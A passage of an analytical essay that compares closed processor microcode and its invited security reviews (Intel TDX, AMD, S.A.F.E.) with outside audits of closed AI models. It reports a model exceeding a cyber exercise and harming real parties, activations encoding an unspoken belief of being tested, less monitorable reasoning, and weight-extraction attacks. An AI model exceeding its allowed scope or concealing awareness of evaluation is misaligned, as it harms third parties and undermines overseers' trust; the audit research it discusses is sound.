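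In the meantime, customers have the makers' advisories. In February 2026, Intel announced updates for a flaw that it rated as low severity and described as "improper handling of values in the microcode flow" (Intel, 2026). A tester can't trigger the flaw from that description, and so can't confirm that the update fixes it, let alone that the update changes nothing else.

### Did secrecy prolong the error or prevent attacks?

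A cryptographer could have spotted the EntrySign mistake in a short written description of AMD's check, but AMD did not publish one. Google's researchers had to reconstruct the check before they could see the flaw, and by then AMD had used the design in five generations of processors. Secrecy kept outside cryptographers from catching the mistake but did not cause it. Intel also kept its check secret, and the one on Goldmont survived scrutiny.

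AMD could reply that nobody is known to have used the flaw in those eight years, and that publishing the design would have revealed it to attackers as well as everyone else. This argument has some merit. Once the chips were on sale, attackers could have used a public description before owners installed fixes, and the slow spread of BIOS updates since 2025 suggests that many owners would not have installed them in time.

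I would not put much weight on the lack of reported attacks, though.

Forged microcode runs beneath the operating system and is erased when the machine restarts, so a victim would have had little chance of noticing it. An intelligence agency could also have found the flaw just as Google did and told nobody. Each year of waiting also meant that more machines were sold that now need new firmware, and some of them will never get it.

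Openness would not have guaranteed an early discovery either. Outsiders knew in 2004 how AMD delivered updates to K8, but nobody published what the updates meant until 2017. Reviewing a description of a signature check is far less work than decoding microcode, though someone still has to be interested enough to do it.

Both sides of this argument underestimate the importance of timing. If AMD had shown the design of the check to outside cryptographers before it sold the first Zen chip, it could have fixed any flaw they found before there were machines to attack or repair. It could have done so without revealing any microcode. Keeping the check secret therefore probably did more harm than good, but EntrySign does little to weaken the case for encrypting the updates.

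## What invited reviewers of processor firmware were shown

The researchers who found EntrySign had to get into AMD's microcode on their own. In other cases, AMD and Intel have invited outsiders to review their technology, given them source code and answered their questions. At least four such reviews have produced detailed public reports since 2022, all about trusted execution environments, the parts of a processor that isolate code and data even from the machine's operator.

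Cloud companies sell this protection with their virtual machines, but few customers can check that it works, so processor makers have a commercial reason to let someone else check it.

### Google's first review of Intel TDX

Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), depends on a chain of Intel programs. A first loader installs a second loader, which installs the TDX module. The module manages the protected virtual machines and keeps the operator's software out of them. A flaw in one program can compromise everything that comes after it in the chain.

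*Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes nine months of work by a Google team in 2022. Intel gave the team the source code of both loaders and the module, along with private design documents. Intel engineers answered questions in regular meetings and through a shared issue tracker. The team had no test machines. It examined 81 potential attack vectors, confirmed 10 security issues, and prompted 5 further changes that made attacks harder. Intel dealt with all 10 before the production release, 9 by changing code and 1 by changing its guide for companies that write the BIOS.

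The worst flaw was in the first loader, which runs with special privileges and blocks interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop what it is doing and run other code. As it exited, the loader restored the caller's interrupt settings just before giving up its privileges. An attacker could use that moment to run code with the loader's privileges and take over TDX. Intel scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The reviewers demonstrated the attack on Intel's simulator because the hardware wasn't ready, according to *Securing the Unseen*, a talk by two of them (Cohen and Eads, 2023). The mistake is visible in a few lines of source code, but a tester without the source would have had little reason to try that exact sequence of steps.

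The review did not cover four other Intel programs that could run on the same chips with the same privileges. A flaw in any of them could have compromised TDX just as badly, and earlier researchers had found vulnerabilities in some.

Intel also published the source code of the loaders and the module that Google had reviewed, but not the microcode.

### The checker inside the encrypted file

TDX treats the BIOS as untrusted, because the operator may control it. But the BIOS also sets up the machine's memory. If it could make two addresses refer to the same memory, for example, the operator might reach protected data through the second address. Intel therefore uses a program called MCHECK to inspect the BIOS's settings before TDX starts, and the rest of the chain relies on MCHECK doing this correctly.

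Intel delivers MCHECK inside the encrypted microcode update, so outsiders can't read it. MCHECK isn't strictly microcode, since it runs as a program on the main processor cores, so encrypting updates hides more than the routines that implement individual instructions.

Google's reviewers had less than black-box access to MCHECK. They had "neither plaintext binary nor source", and no test machine on which to probe it from outside. They listed the settings that a hostile BIOS might use against TDX and asked Intel about them. Intel's engineers confirmed that MCHECK checked many of the sensitive settings, or that something else blocked the attack. They also said that Intel had put significant effort into reviewing MCHECK. Aktas and colleagues could not verify how robust the checks were, and they acknowledged that some aspects of the review "are based on trust".

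Intel's answers may all have been right, but one of the flaws that Google found suggests that a reviewer with the full list of checks could spot missing ones. In one of its modes, TDX marks each block of protected memory with a single bit. An attacker who can flip bits in memory might forge that mark. Error-correcting memory makes this much harder, but the BIOS can turn error correction off. According to Cohen and Eads, nothing in the pre-release version checked that it was on. Intel added a check, probably in MCHECK, since the 2023 report includes error correction among the settings that MCHECK verifies. The reviewers found this gap by reasoning about the rest of the system and had no way to tell whether there were others.

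Google's reviewers urged Intel to publish the MCHECK source code, but it was still unavailable when Google reviewed TDX again in 2025. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) described MCHECK's operation as "undocumented, closed source, and complex".

Neither report gives Intel's reason. A published list of checks might help attackers look for settings that Intel forgot. That risk is a reason to delay publication, but a weak reason to withhold the code from Google, whose staff were already handling unfixed TDX flaws in confidence. Intel may have wanted to protect trade secrets, or it may have a rule against showing outsiders the contents of a microcode update.

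### The second review, with a live machine

The 2025 review covered TDX 1.5, which can move a running protected virtual machine from one computer to another. The module had grown by 34,862 lines since version 1.0. Intel supplied documentation and guidance, and this time Google had a machine that could run TDX. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), Intel's account of the five-month project, notes that the source code under review was already public, so reviewers no longer needed special access to it.

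Google found five vulnerabilities, and Valamehr counted another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements. The most serious vulnerability let the operator of the receiving machine interrupt a live migration and switch the arriving virtual machine into a debugging mode, which let the operator read its memory. Intel had already shipped these vulnerabilities, whereas the flaws Google found in 2022 were in pre-release code. Google had never enabled live migration in production, so its customers were not exposed to the most serious vulnerability.

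The live machine let the team prove that this attack worked and helped them rule out another. They had noticed a pattern in the code that looked as if it could leak memory, but the exploit they wrote for it failed. Intel then confirmed that the processor stops the relevant kind of speculative execution at that point. From the source code alone, the team could only have called the leak possible.

The reviewers also had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, search the code for leaks of this type. It went through 97 functions in about five hours and produced around 200 reports, which people spent about three days reducing to 16 plausible cases. Nine of those already had protection, five were new problems that Intel acknowledged, and two were not exploitable. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and this kind of search will get cheaper. That weakens the excuse that few people have time to review low-level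 code, but the obstacle to reviewing MCHECK is lack of access.

Intel chose the date on which Google could publish. Intel released fixes between September and December 2025 and set disclosure for February 10, 2026, because cloud companies need months to test updates this deep in the system and customers have to adjust their own checks. These are good reasons, and Google accepted them.

Customers can learn something about the hidden part from attestation, which includes a security version number for the microcode. The number can show that a machine has a recent update, and so a recent MCHECK, but not what MCHECK checks. Swidowski and colleagues pointed out that if an operator updates the microcode on a running machine, the attestation report doesn't change until a separate signing program restarts, and nothing prompts the virtual machine to request a new report.

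They also recommended that Intel let other companies write their own TDX modules. This would give those companies a little of the control DEC offered its customers in the 1970s, but one layer above microcode. A replacement module would still depend on Intel's MCHECK.

### Other invited reviews

Microsoft's researchers examined the same version of TDX before Google did. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes four months of work that ended with two weeks together on site. The reviewers examined 29 attack vectors, confirmed six vulnerabilities and made 15 recommendations. Three of the vulnerabilities broke TDX's central guarantee to customers. The Microsoft team built an emulator that runs the second loader and the TDX module without TDX hardware, and later released it publicly.

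MCHECK was out of scope, although the report says the security of everything reviewed depended on it. In an audit report, "out of scope" might mean that the reviewers ran out of time, that they didn't think the component mattered, or that the maker wouldn't provide it. The 2026 Google report is more useful on this point because it states that the source was unavailable.

Two of the report's five authors worked for Intel. Their help probably made the review faster and more accurate, but it also makes the report a joint statement rather than an independent auditor's opinion. One review was also not enough, since Microsoft had found missing checks in the code that imports a virtual machine during a move, and Google later found its most serious flaw in the same process.

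AMD had earlier invited Google to review its server chips' secure processor, a small separate processor that manages start-up and the encryption keys for protected virtual machines. Forshaw (2022) wrote that AMD had granted access to the source code and provided production chips for hardware tests, and that the review led to 19 fixes. Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Google Partner in Unprecedented, EPYC Cybersecurity Effort* called the access "seemingly unprecedented".

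| Review | Subject | Where reviewers ran tests | Confirmed issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022 | AMD secure processor | Production chips | 19 |
| Google, 2023 | Intel TDX 1.0 | Intel's simulator | 10 |
| Microsoft and Intel, 2024 | Intel TDX 1.5 | Microsoft's emulator | 6 |
| Google, 2026 | Intel TDX 1.5 | Live machine | 5 |

The falling numbers don't mean that the firmware became safer, since the reviews covered different code in different depth.

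The team that reviewed AMD's firmware did find an error in microcode. Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues (2022) explained in *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review* that the main cores' microcode accepted addresses anywhere in a two-megabyte region, while the secure processor's firmware had set aside only one megabyte. The reviewers used the mismatch to overwrite protected data. AMD fixed it by having the firmware, which Google could read, set aside the full two megabytes.

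In another test, the team tried an instruction that, according to AMD's manual, discards recent changes held in the processor's cache. If it did, an attacker might use it to undo security updates to a protected table. The changes survived, which was reassuring but contradicted the manual. The reviewers could only suggest that the instruction behaves differently when the protection is on. Someone able to read the microcode might have been able to explain the result.

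The same report advised designers to publish the details of cryptographic protocols and seek review before building them. AMD had not done that for its microcode signature check, which was faulty on this generation of chips too.

Lagar-Cavilla and Cohen wrote in *Security through collaboration*, a blog post about the review, that AMD was working toward open-source security firmware. AMD then announced in August 2023 that it had published the source code of its protection for virtual machines (AMD, 2023). So both companies eventually showed the public code of a kind they had first shown to invited reviewers. Neither has done this with microcode, and none of the four reports lists microcode source among the material reviewers received.

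### Short reports from approved firms

Most buyers of data-center hardware can't assemble a team like Google's. In October 2023 the Open Compute Project, a nonprofit for data-center technology, launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement program (S.A.F.E.) so that many buyers could rely on one review. It began with three approved review firms, Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group. AMD, Intel and the memory maker SK hynix took part.

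*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the process from NCC Group's point of view. The maker hands over internal design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its experts, and a review may include the firmware's source code. The reviewers work out what attackers might attempt and look for vulnerabilities in each component. A more demanding review also covers how components interact, and the most demanding one includes physical attacks on the device. The maker gets a detailed report, fixes what it chooses to, and can ask for a retest.

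IOActive (2026) offers its clients a confidential full report and a short, digitally signed one for publication. According to Kondziela and colleagues, even the short report is published only if the maker explicitly asks. Unlike government certification, the review has no pass or fail result. The reviewing firm can refuse to issue the short report if it has not seen enough, which gives it some leverage, but outsiders may never learn of the refusal.

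Each of the program's endorsements applies to one combination of product and firmware, and a new release needs a new review of what changed. This partly solves the problem of audits that go out of date unnoticed. The organizers also hope that using approved firms will reduce makers' competitive objections to sharing source code.

S.A.F.E. could cover microcode, which the Open Compute Project's *The OCP Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) Program* lists among the kinds of updatable code that need assurance. But none of the reports that participants have publicized is about the microcode of a CPU, the main processor in a computer. According to Microsoft, the first reports covered an AMD graphics processor, an SK hynix storage drive and Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips. The firmware company AMI later announced reports on its BIOS for AMD servers and on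 firmware for remote server management. A report on CPU microcode may exist, but its maker would have good reason to advertise it.

A maker can disclose much more, as the review of Caliptra shows. NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities in it and published the full report after the developers had addressed them. The code was already public, so little in the report needed to be kept secret.

### Who gets invited and who pays

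The invited reviewers came from large cloud companies or commercial security firms. Popular Science reported that Intel invited Google because organizations need a way to know that TDX is secure before relying on it. Google and Microsoft staffed their reviews with their own employees, so they presumably bore much of the cost. Under S.A.F.E., the maker picks a firm from the approved list and, as the client, presumably pays it.

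Both arrangements create conflicts of interest. A cloud company wants to find flaws before attackers do, to protect its customers' data, but it also sells the service under review. Google's 2022 and 2023 reports both concluded that the technology met "a high security bar". A hired firm wants the maker to hire it again. The Open Compute Project acknowledges in its framework document that conflicts of interest reduce the value of reports. A committee vets each firm, giving most weight to sample reports. The project asks firms to justify why a vulnerability probably doesn't exist, which it considers much harder than showing that one does.

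The published findings suggest that the cloud companies did not soften their reviews. They described attacks that defeated products they were selling or about to sell, and Google publicly criticized Intel over MCHECK. Limited access is the more serious problem. Google buys server processors on an enormous scale and had already helped Intel fix dangerous flaws. If it could not get the MCHECK source in 2022 or 2025, an ordinary customer has little chance. An auditing firm might do better because it doesn't negotiate chip prices with Intel, but there is no public example of one that has.

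The public record of invited audits also has gaps. AMD (2026) disclosed server-processor flaws found in audits "performed internally and by third parties". A reader can't tell from the bulletin's summary who the third parties were or what AMD let them see.

### What the microcode record predicts

Suppose the developers of closed AI models behave as processor makers have. Then an outsider should expect the following:

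1. Anyone may test behavior. Customers can send a model prompts and study the answers, much as Domas ran instructions on ordinary chips.
2. The maker chooses which documents to release. They may be long and useful, but they won't necessarily answer an auditor's most important question.
3. Selected partners see the surrounding code. For a model, this might be the software that filters requests or monitors the model's actions, and some of it may later become public.
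4. The core stays unseen, even by those partners. Here the core means the weights and the training configuration.
5. Knowledge of the core comes late and uninvited, through leaks, break-ins or mistakes by the developer.

The evidence for this comes mostly from two companies and is strongest for Intel. Google's team called for the MCHECK source to be published in its 2023 report, and reported in 2026 that it was still unavailable. The 2022 report on AMD doesn't mention a request for microcode, so AMD might have agreed to share it if asked.

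The fourth prediction is the boldest and the easiest to disprove. A single developer could disprove it by letting an outside auditor analyze its weights or read the configuration of a training run, which would go further than Intel did with Google.

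## How closed weights differ from closed microcode

AI developers' position differs from that of processor makers more than those predictions assume. Some of the differences make outside inspection less likely than the microcode record suggests, and others make it more likely.

### Customers have the chip but not the weights

Everyone who buys a processor gets a copy of its microcode, and the uninvited research depended on that. Domas scanned ordinary machines, Koppe and Kollenda's group put a chip under an electron microscope, and the Google team behind EntrySign loaded altered microcode into computers it controlled. AMD and Intel could not stop this work and might not have known about it until somebody told them.

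A customer of a closed-weight model never has the weights, and the developer can log or limit the customer's prompts or close the account. To read the weights without permission, someone has to break into the developer's servers or find an insider willing to leak them. A university won't publish an audit done that way. An enthusiast could photograph a V20 four decades after its launch because the chips still existed, but when a developer retires a closed model, outsiders have no old copy to study.

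Even ordinary testing of a hosted model is less independent than testing a chip. Intel couldn't see which instructions Domas tried, but an evaluator who sends private test questions to a hosted model risks the developer recording them and using them in training, which would ruin the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that most work on access concentrates on protecting the developer's secrets and overlooks the evaluator's.

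Uninvited researchers can still infer a few facts about a closed model from its answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer from each of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo, which is the length of the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. Most providers have since removed or restricted the features this work relied on, much as Intel patched the flaw that had exposed Goldmont's microcode.

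*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still estimated the hidden dimension despite API restrictions, with an average error of 23% across 32 models. For models above three billion weights, its estimates of the number of layers and weights were off by about 53% on average. All 32 models had open weights, so the estimates could be checked against the true values. The method also needed more than 200 billion tokens per model, which would cost over $200,000 at a dollar per million.

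*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) sets lower bounds on the size of 21 closed models using only the text they return. The bounds grew a lot between generations for some developers and stayed under a ceiling for others. They can help someone judge whether a model's price is fair, but not find out what the model learned or how its developer trained it.

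Outsiders can therefore do little uninvited research on closed weights, though such research produced most of what the public knows about microcode. But a developer that keeps its weights on a server also has less need than Intel or AMD to delay an auditor's report while customers install a fix. AMD had a decent reason to keep EntrySign quiet for months, because every affected machine needed new firmware and many owners were slow to install it. The developer of a hosted model can add a filter, go back to an earlier version or withdraw the service for all its customers at once, though retraining may take longer.

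### Nobody can simply read a set of weights

Decoded microcode is a program, so once Borrello and colleagues had decoded Goldmont's, they could trace the chip's update check and look for mistakes. Intel's engineers can do this more easily because they have the source code. Model weights have no source code, so even the developer, who has every number, can't look up what any one of them is for.

Researchers therefore study what happens inside a model while it runs. Each of the model's internal units, called neurons, outputs a number, and lists of these numbers are the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a person learns nothing from looking at the raw lists.

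Interpretability research tries to explain what a model's weights do. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models completely, by splitting a network into understandable parts and showing how those parts produce the model's behavior, but this has proved difficult. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December that the team now puts more emphasis on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

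Some researchers are more optimistic about full explanations. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread the evidence for a long-held belief that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata estimates that in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron responses serve one main function, about 7% serve two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. An earlier project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

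If that holds up, it is a big change, but Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis and describes the Qwen audits as preliminary. Knowing each neuron's job is also more like knowing what each step of microcode does than like following a whole routine. In a network with a million neurons, the unexplained 2 to 4% would be 20,000 to 40,000 neurons, and an auditor who has to confirm that a model has no hidden tendencies can't leave them out.

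A less ambitious approach is to translate activations into ordinary language without explaining the whole network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. If the rebuilt version is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases in which the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this.

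The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly require the description to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods.

An outside auditor who wanted such a translator for a closed model would need more than permission to look at the weights, because building one requires copying the model and training the copies. The auditor would have to either do this on the developer's machines or borrow the developer's own translator and check that too.

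An auditor would learn less from access to weights than from access to microcode, which may make developers more willing to grant it. A competitor's engineer could pick up a good idea from an afternoon with Intel's microcode source, but would get very little from an afternoon with a trillion weights. The developer can also benefit from an audit, since it doesn't fully know what its own model contains. Google's reviewers helped Intel by finding the flaw in the TDX loader, but Intel could have found it by reading its own code.

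The need for internal access is also growing. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As written reasoning becomes less informative, auditors who see only text will miss more, and developers will find it harder to argue that text is enough.

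### Models have no instruction manual

For most instructions, a processor manual gives the exact result that each input should produce. In 1994, a single wrong quotient was therefore enough to prove that the Pentium had a fault. Manuals have gaps, as Domas and Google's reviewers of AMD's chips found, but the maker and the tester usually agree on what an error is.

AI developers publish prose documents about how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents leave much to judgment, so two careful readers may disagree about whether a particular answer was honest enough or whether the model should have refused. A developer that dislikes an auditor's finding can call it an edge case or a matter of interpretation, and the developer may be right.

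This makes reports weaker, but probably makes invitations to test behavior more common. A processor maker checks a chip against its design, while an AI developer has to find out what a model can do after training it, and some of the people who can help work elsewhere. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of evaluators in national-security fields such as cybersecurity, whose test questions may be too sensitive to share with the developer. These evaluators also want a version of the model without its usual safeguards, to see the most it can do. Processor makers have less need for this kind of help.

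Even without a manual, some claims about a model can and should be exact. "No grader saw the model's reasoning" is a claim about the inputs to a computer program, and it is as exact as anything in a processor manual. The difficulty for auditors is getting access to the records needed to check it.

### Stolen weights are the product

If someone stole the readable form of a microcode update, a competitor might learn a technique from it and an attacker might find a flaw, but neither would get a processor. The microcode is of little use without the chip it was written for, and anyone who has that chip already has the microcode.

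Stolen weights are much more dangerous than stolen microcode because they are almost the whole product, and a thief can rent the hardware to run them. The thief could sell access to the model, or train it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, a figure from 2024, and note that companies and governments increasingly treat the security of weights as a matter of national security. They add that developers also have reason to withhold activations if someone could use them to reconstruct the model.

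The developer also cannot undo the theft. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma observe in *Untangling AI Openness* that once weights are public, developers cannot patch the copies or enforce safeguards on them. The same must be true of weights that a thief keeps private. AMD, by contrast, could repair its signature check, though only on machines whose owners installed the update.

This is the best reason an AI developer has for turning auditors away, and Intel probably had no reason as good for keeping the MCHECK source from Google. Because of it, auditors are much less likely to be allowed to take away a copy of the weights than the microcode record suggests. But Google didn't need to take away a copy of anything to review TDX, and a model's auditor can run the analysis on the developer's machines and leave with the results.

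The weights of a large model are harder for a reviewer to steal than microcode because there is far more data to copy. The entire microcode of the NEC V20 is less than four kilobytes, and a dishonest reviewer could photograph it off a screen. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the developer let no more than ten megabytes leave the audit room each day, a reviewer would need 100,000 days, or about 274 years, to smuggle it all out.

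That calculation covers only the theft of a complete copy. A reviewer could also remember how the model is built, which is valuable knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, learning two years' worth of a rival's methods would cut the computing power needed by a factor of eight. Letting an outsider run code next to the weights also gives hackers one more account to attack. A developer can reasonably insist on its own premises, vetted staff and a limit on what leaves the building. If it still refuses access on those terms, fear of theft doesn't explain much, and the real reason is probably cost, trade secrets or worry about what the auditor would find.

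### A new model changes everything at once

Intel usually publishes microcode updates a few times a year, and each one can override only a small part of the microcode built into the chip. Anyone who understood one version could understand the next by reading the part that changed.

In a model, even a short round of extra training can shift nearly every weight slightly. A list of a trillion small changes is almost useless for working out what the model will now do differently, so auditors have to redo much of their work.

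New model versions also arrive quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 was recent when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described their audit of it in May 2026, and by early December Lindsey was comparing Claude Mythos 5.2 with its predecessors. Google's first review of TDX took nine months. A model review of that length could easily end after most customers had moved to the model's successor. Processors stay in service for many years, so even a late report can help their owners.

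Frequent model releases discourage deep inspection. A developer with a release date will prefer a two-week review, and an auditor may accept one because a longer review would be out of date by the time it was published. Auditors could save some time by keeping their tools and staff in place between releases, as the S.A.F.E. program does when it reviews only what changed in new firmware, but they would still have to rerun most of their tests on the new weights.

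### Open models are good for practice

Anyone can download an open-weight model, keep it indefinitely, test it without the developer watching and run any calculation on it, none of which a closed model allows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released translators for popular open models, and Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3. These results make it harder for developers of closed models to claim that such analysis is impractical at their models' scale.

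Studying an open product does not settle a claim about a closed one. Sun Microsystems published the design of its UltraSPARC T1 processor in 2006, and an engineer could learn a great deal about processors from it but still not know how many instructions Intel's latest microcode update changed. Open models have the same limit. OpenAI has released an open-weight model, but an auditor who studied every neuron in it could not vouch for GPT-6 Astra. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of them to carry over.

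Even for the open model, the weights may not be enough for an audit. Nobel and colleagues treat openness as a separate question for each part of an AI system, including the training data, source code, weights, hidden instructions given to a deployed model, and operating records. A developer can publish the weights and withhold the rest, including the training records.

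## What outside auditors of closed models have been shown

An auditor who wants more than a closed model's answers to prompts has to ask the developer, and in early 2025 developers seldom agreed. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, found that most outside assessments were black-box. They thought deeper assessments were best done on the developer's premises, but considered that unfeasible at the time. By October 2026, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, were working in Anthropic's offices.

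Much of the detailed public evidence about outside auditors' access to closed models comes from METR, and most of that concerns Anthropic. It is good evidence of what a fairly willing developer will do, but not of what other developers will do.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits that reach the same conclusion can deserve very different amounts of confidence. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

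| Level | What the auditor does | Readiness in January 2026 | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The peak of current practice | Baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at the company as a whole | Near-term goal | Companies closest to the state of the art |
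| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible | Early pilots |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible | Later pilots |

A level describes how much the auditor had to take on trust, not how well the company did. Google's first review of Intel TDX would get different levels for different components, because the reviewers read the loaders' source code themselves but relied solely on what Intel's engineers told them about MCHECK.

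Three of the paper's authors work for METR and two for Apollo Research, another evaluation group. They have an interest in more auditing, but they also know better than most people what developers have agreed to so far. According to the paper, developers that grant access usually write a separate contract each time, rarely publish its terms, and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

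Practice has changed since January. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment the month before, and had also signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. The team's six members got company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

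This looks more like AAL-2 than AAL-1, because METR's main publication since then is about how much AI is speeding up research across Anthropic rather than about one model. But it still covers only one question at one developer, and AAL-2 calls for a broader review. AAL-4 is much further away, because a company determined to deceive an auditor who works on its laptop and through its tools could make those tools display false information.

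### Outputs and model versions

Auditors gain the least from an invitation to inspect a model's outputs, because anyone with an account can see them. The main benefit is seeing them before release, when the developer can still change the release if auditors find a problem. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release and published summaries in June and September 2026, as listed in METR's *Updates*.

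Evaluators with access to several versions of a model can see a trend. METR has estimated "time horizons" for Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6. A time horizon is the length of software task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. All four models were commercially available, so METR could make these estimates without much help.

Developers have also let an outside auditor test models that customers cannot use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR their most capable internal models to test. METR wanted to know whether AI agents used inside these companies might deliberately cause harm there. Testing public models would have provided only weak evidence, since a developer's staff may use considerably stronger ones.

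An auditor who tests several versions also needs to know which one they are testing. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer has a motive to show evaluators a cautious version and sell customers a more useful one. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would identify it precisely without revealing how it works. But an identifier, like the revision number on a microcode update, is reliable only if the maker assigns it honestly.

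### Versions without safeguards

Evaluators who get a model without its usual safeguards, so that they can test its full capabilities, can also compare it with the released version to see how much the safeguards achieve.

In 2026, Anthropic gave the UK's AISI a version of Claude Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards disabled. To test its hacking ability, AISI asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the internet connected, as it usually did then. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer connects such tests to the internet by default.

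Four other incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by one of Anthropic's evaluation partners. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. These models also ran without the usual cyber safeguards.

So the danger of lending out a model without its safeguards is real. Nothing comparable happened when AMD gave Google production chips to test, because a chip on a bench doesn't act on its own. But the danger is mostly a reason to isolate the test. If auditors had to leave the safeguards on, they would learn how well the safeguards hide the model's abilities, but little about the abilities themselves.

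### Written reasoning

Developers often show customers only a summary of a model's chain of thought, or none of it. In the pilot with four developers, METR received the raw text. Sharing it is a concession, because a competitor who obtained the text could learn how the model approaches problems and might be able to train its own model on it.

The raw text of an agent's reasoning gives an auditor the best available view of what the agent was trying to do. If the agent breaks a rule, its reasoning may show whether it misunderstood the rule or decided to ignore it. A summary could leave out the sentence that matters, and the auditor wouldn't know.

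METR's access in this pilot was good for studying current behavior, but even raw reasoning is only indirect evidence of whether a grader penalized that reasoning in training.

### Probabilities, internal activity and weights

Documented cases are much harder to find once an auditor wants to look behind the text.

Output probabilities are the most modest request. Bucknall and colleagues explain that having these probabilities saves an evaluator from asking the same question repeatedly. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 70% of the time. An evaluator who can see the probabilities gets that figure from one query, while one who can't has to repeat the question and count. After 100 repeats the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, and reducing it to one point takes 2,100 repeats. Probabilities are also necessary for some standard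 scores, such as the Brier score, which measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They help less with long agent tasks, where success depends on thousands of successive choices.

Developers have reason to withhold this kind of output, because Carlini and colleagues used it to recover one layer from each of two OpenAI models. A trusted evaluator under contract poses less risk than the general public, so a developer could restore the output for auditors alone.

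Access to a model's internal activity would let auditors experiment on the model as well as question it. Tlaie and Farrell describe "steering", in which a researcher adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations and watches how its behavior changes. If adding a pattern associated with caution makes the model behave quite differently in a test, the change is a clue to what was driving its behavior before. Researchers can also erase a concept from the activations and see whether the behavior persists. Anthropic itself did the work that turned Claude Opus 4.6's activations into words, and METR's published accounts mostly cover models' text, company records and conversations with staff.

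There is no public record of any outsider receiving a copy of a closed frontier model's weights for an audit, though a government body may have an unannounced arrangement.

"Employee-like access" doesn't necessarily include the raw weights, because developers have reason to keep those from most of their own employees. But an auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights. Tlaie and Farrell describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any process on the model without copying its weights. That would be enough for the steering experiments and even for retraining the model. No developer is publicly known to have offered an outside auditor full access of this kind.

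The prediction from the microcode record, that even selected partners would not see the core, has held so far for weights but is less certain for the training configuration. Anthropic said it could not publish some things, including "compute or training information", and would instead give evaluators deep access to its information. METR's staff may therefore already have seen training records of a kind that Intel never showed Google for MCHECK. If so, the public can't yet tell which records they saw or how complete those were.

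### Documents and staff

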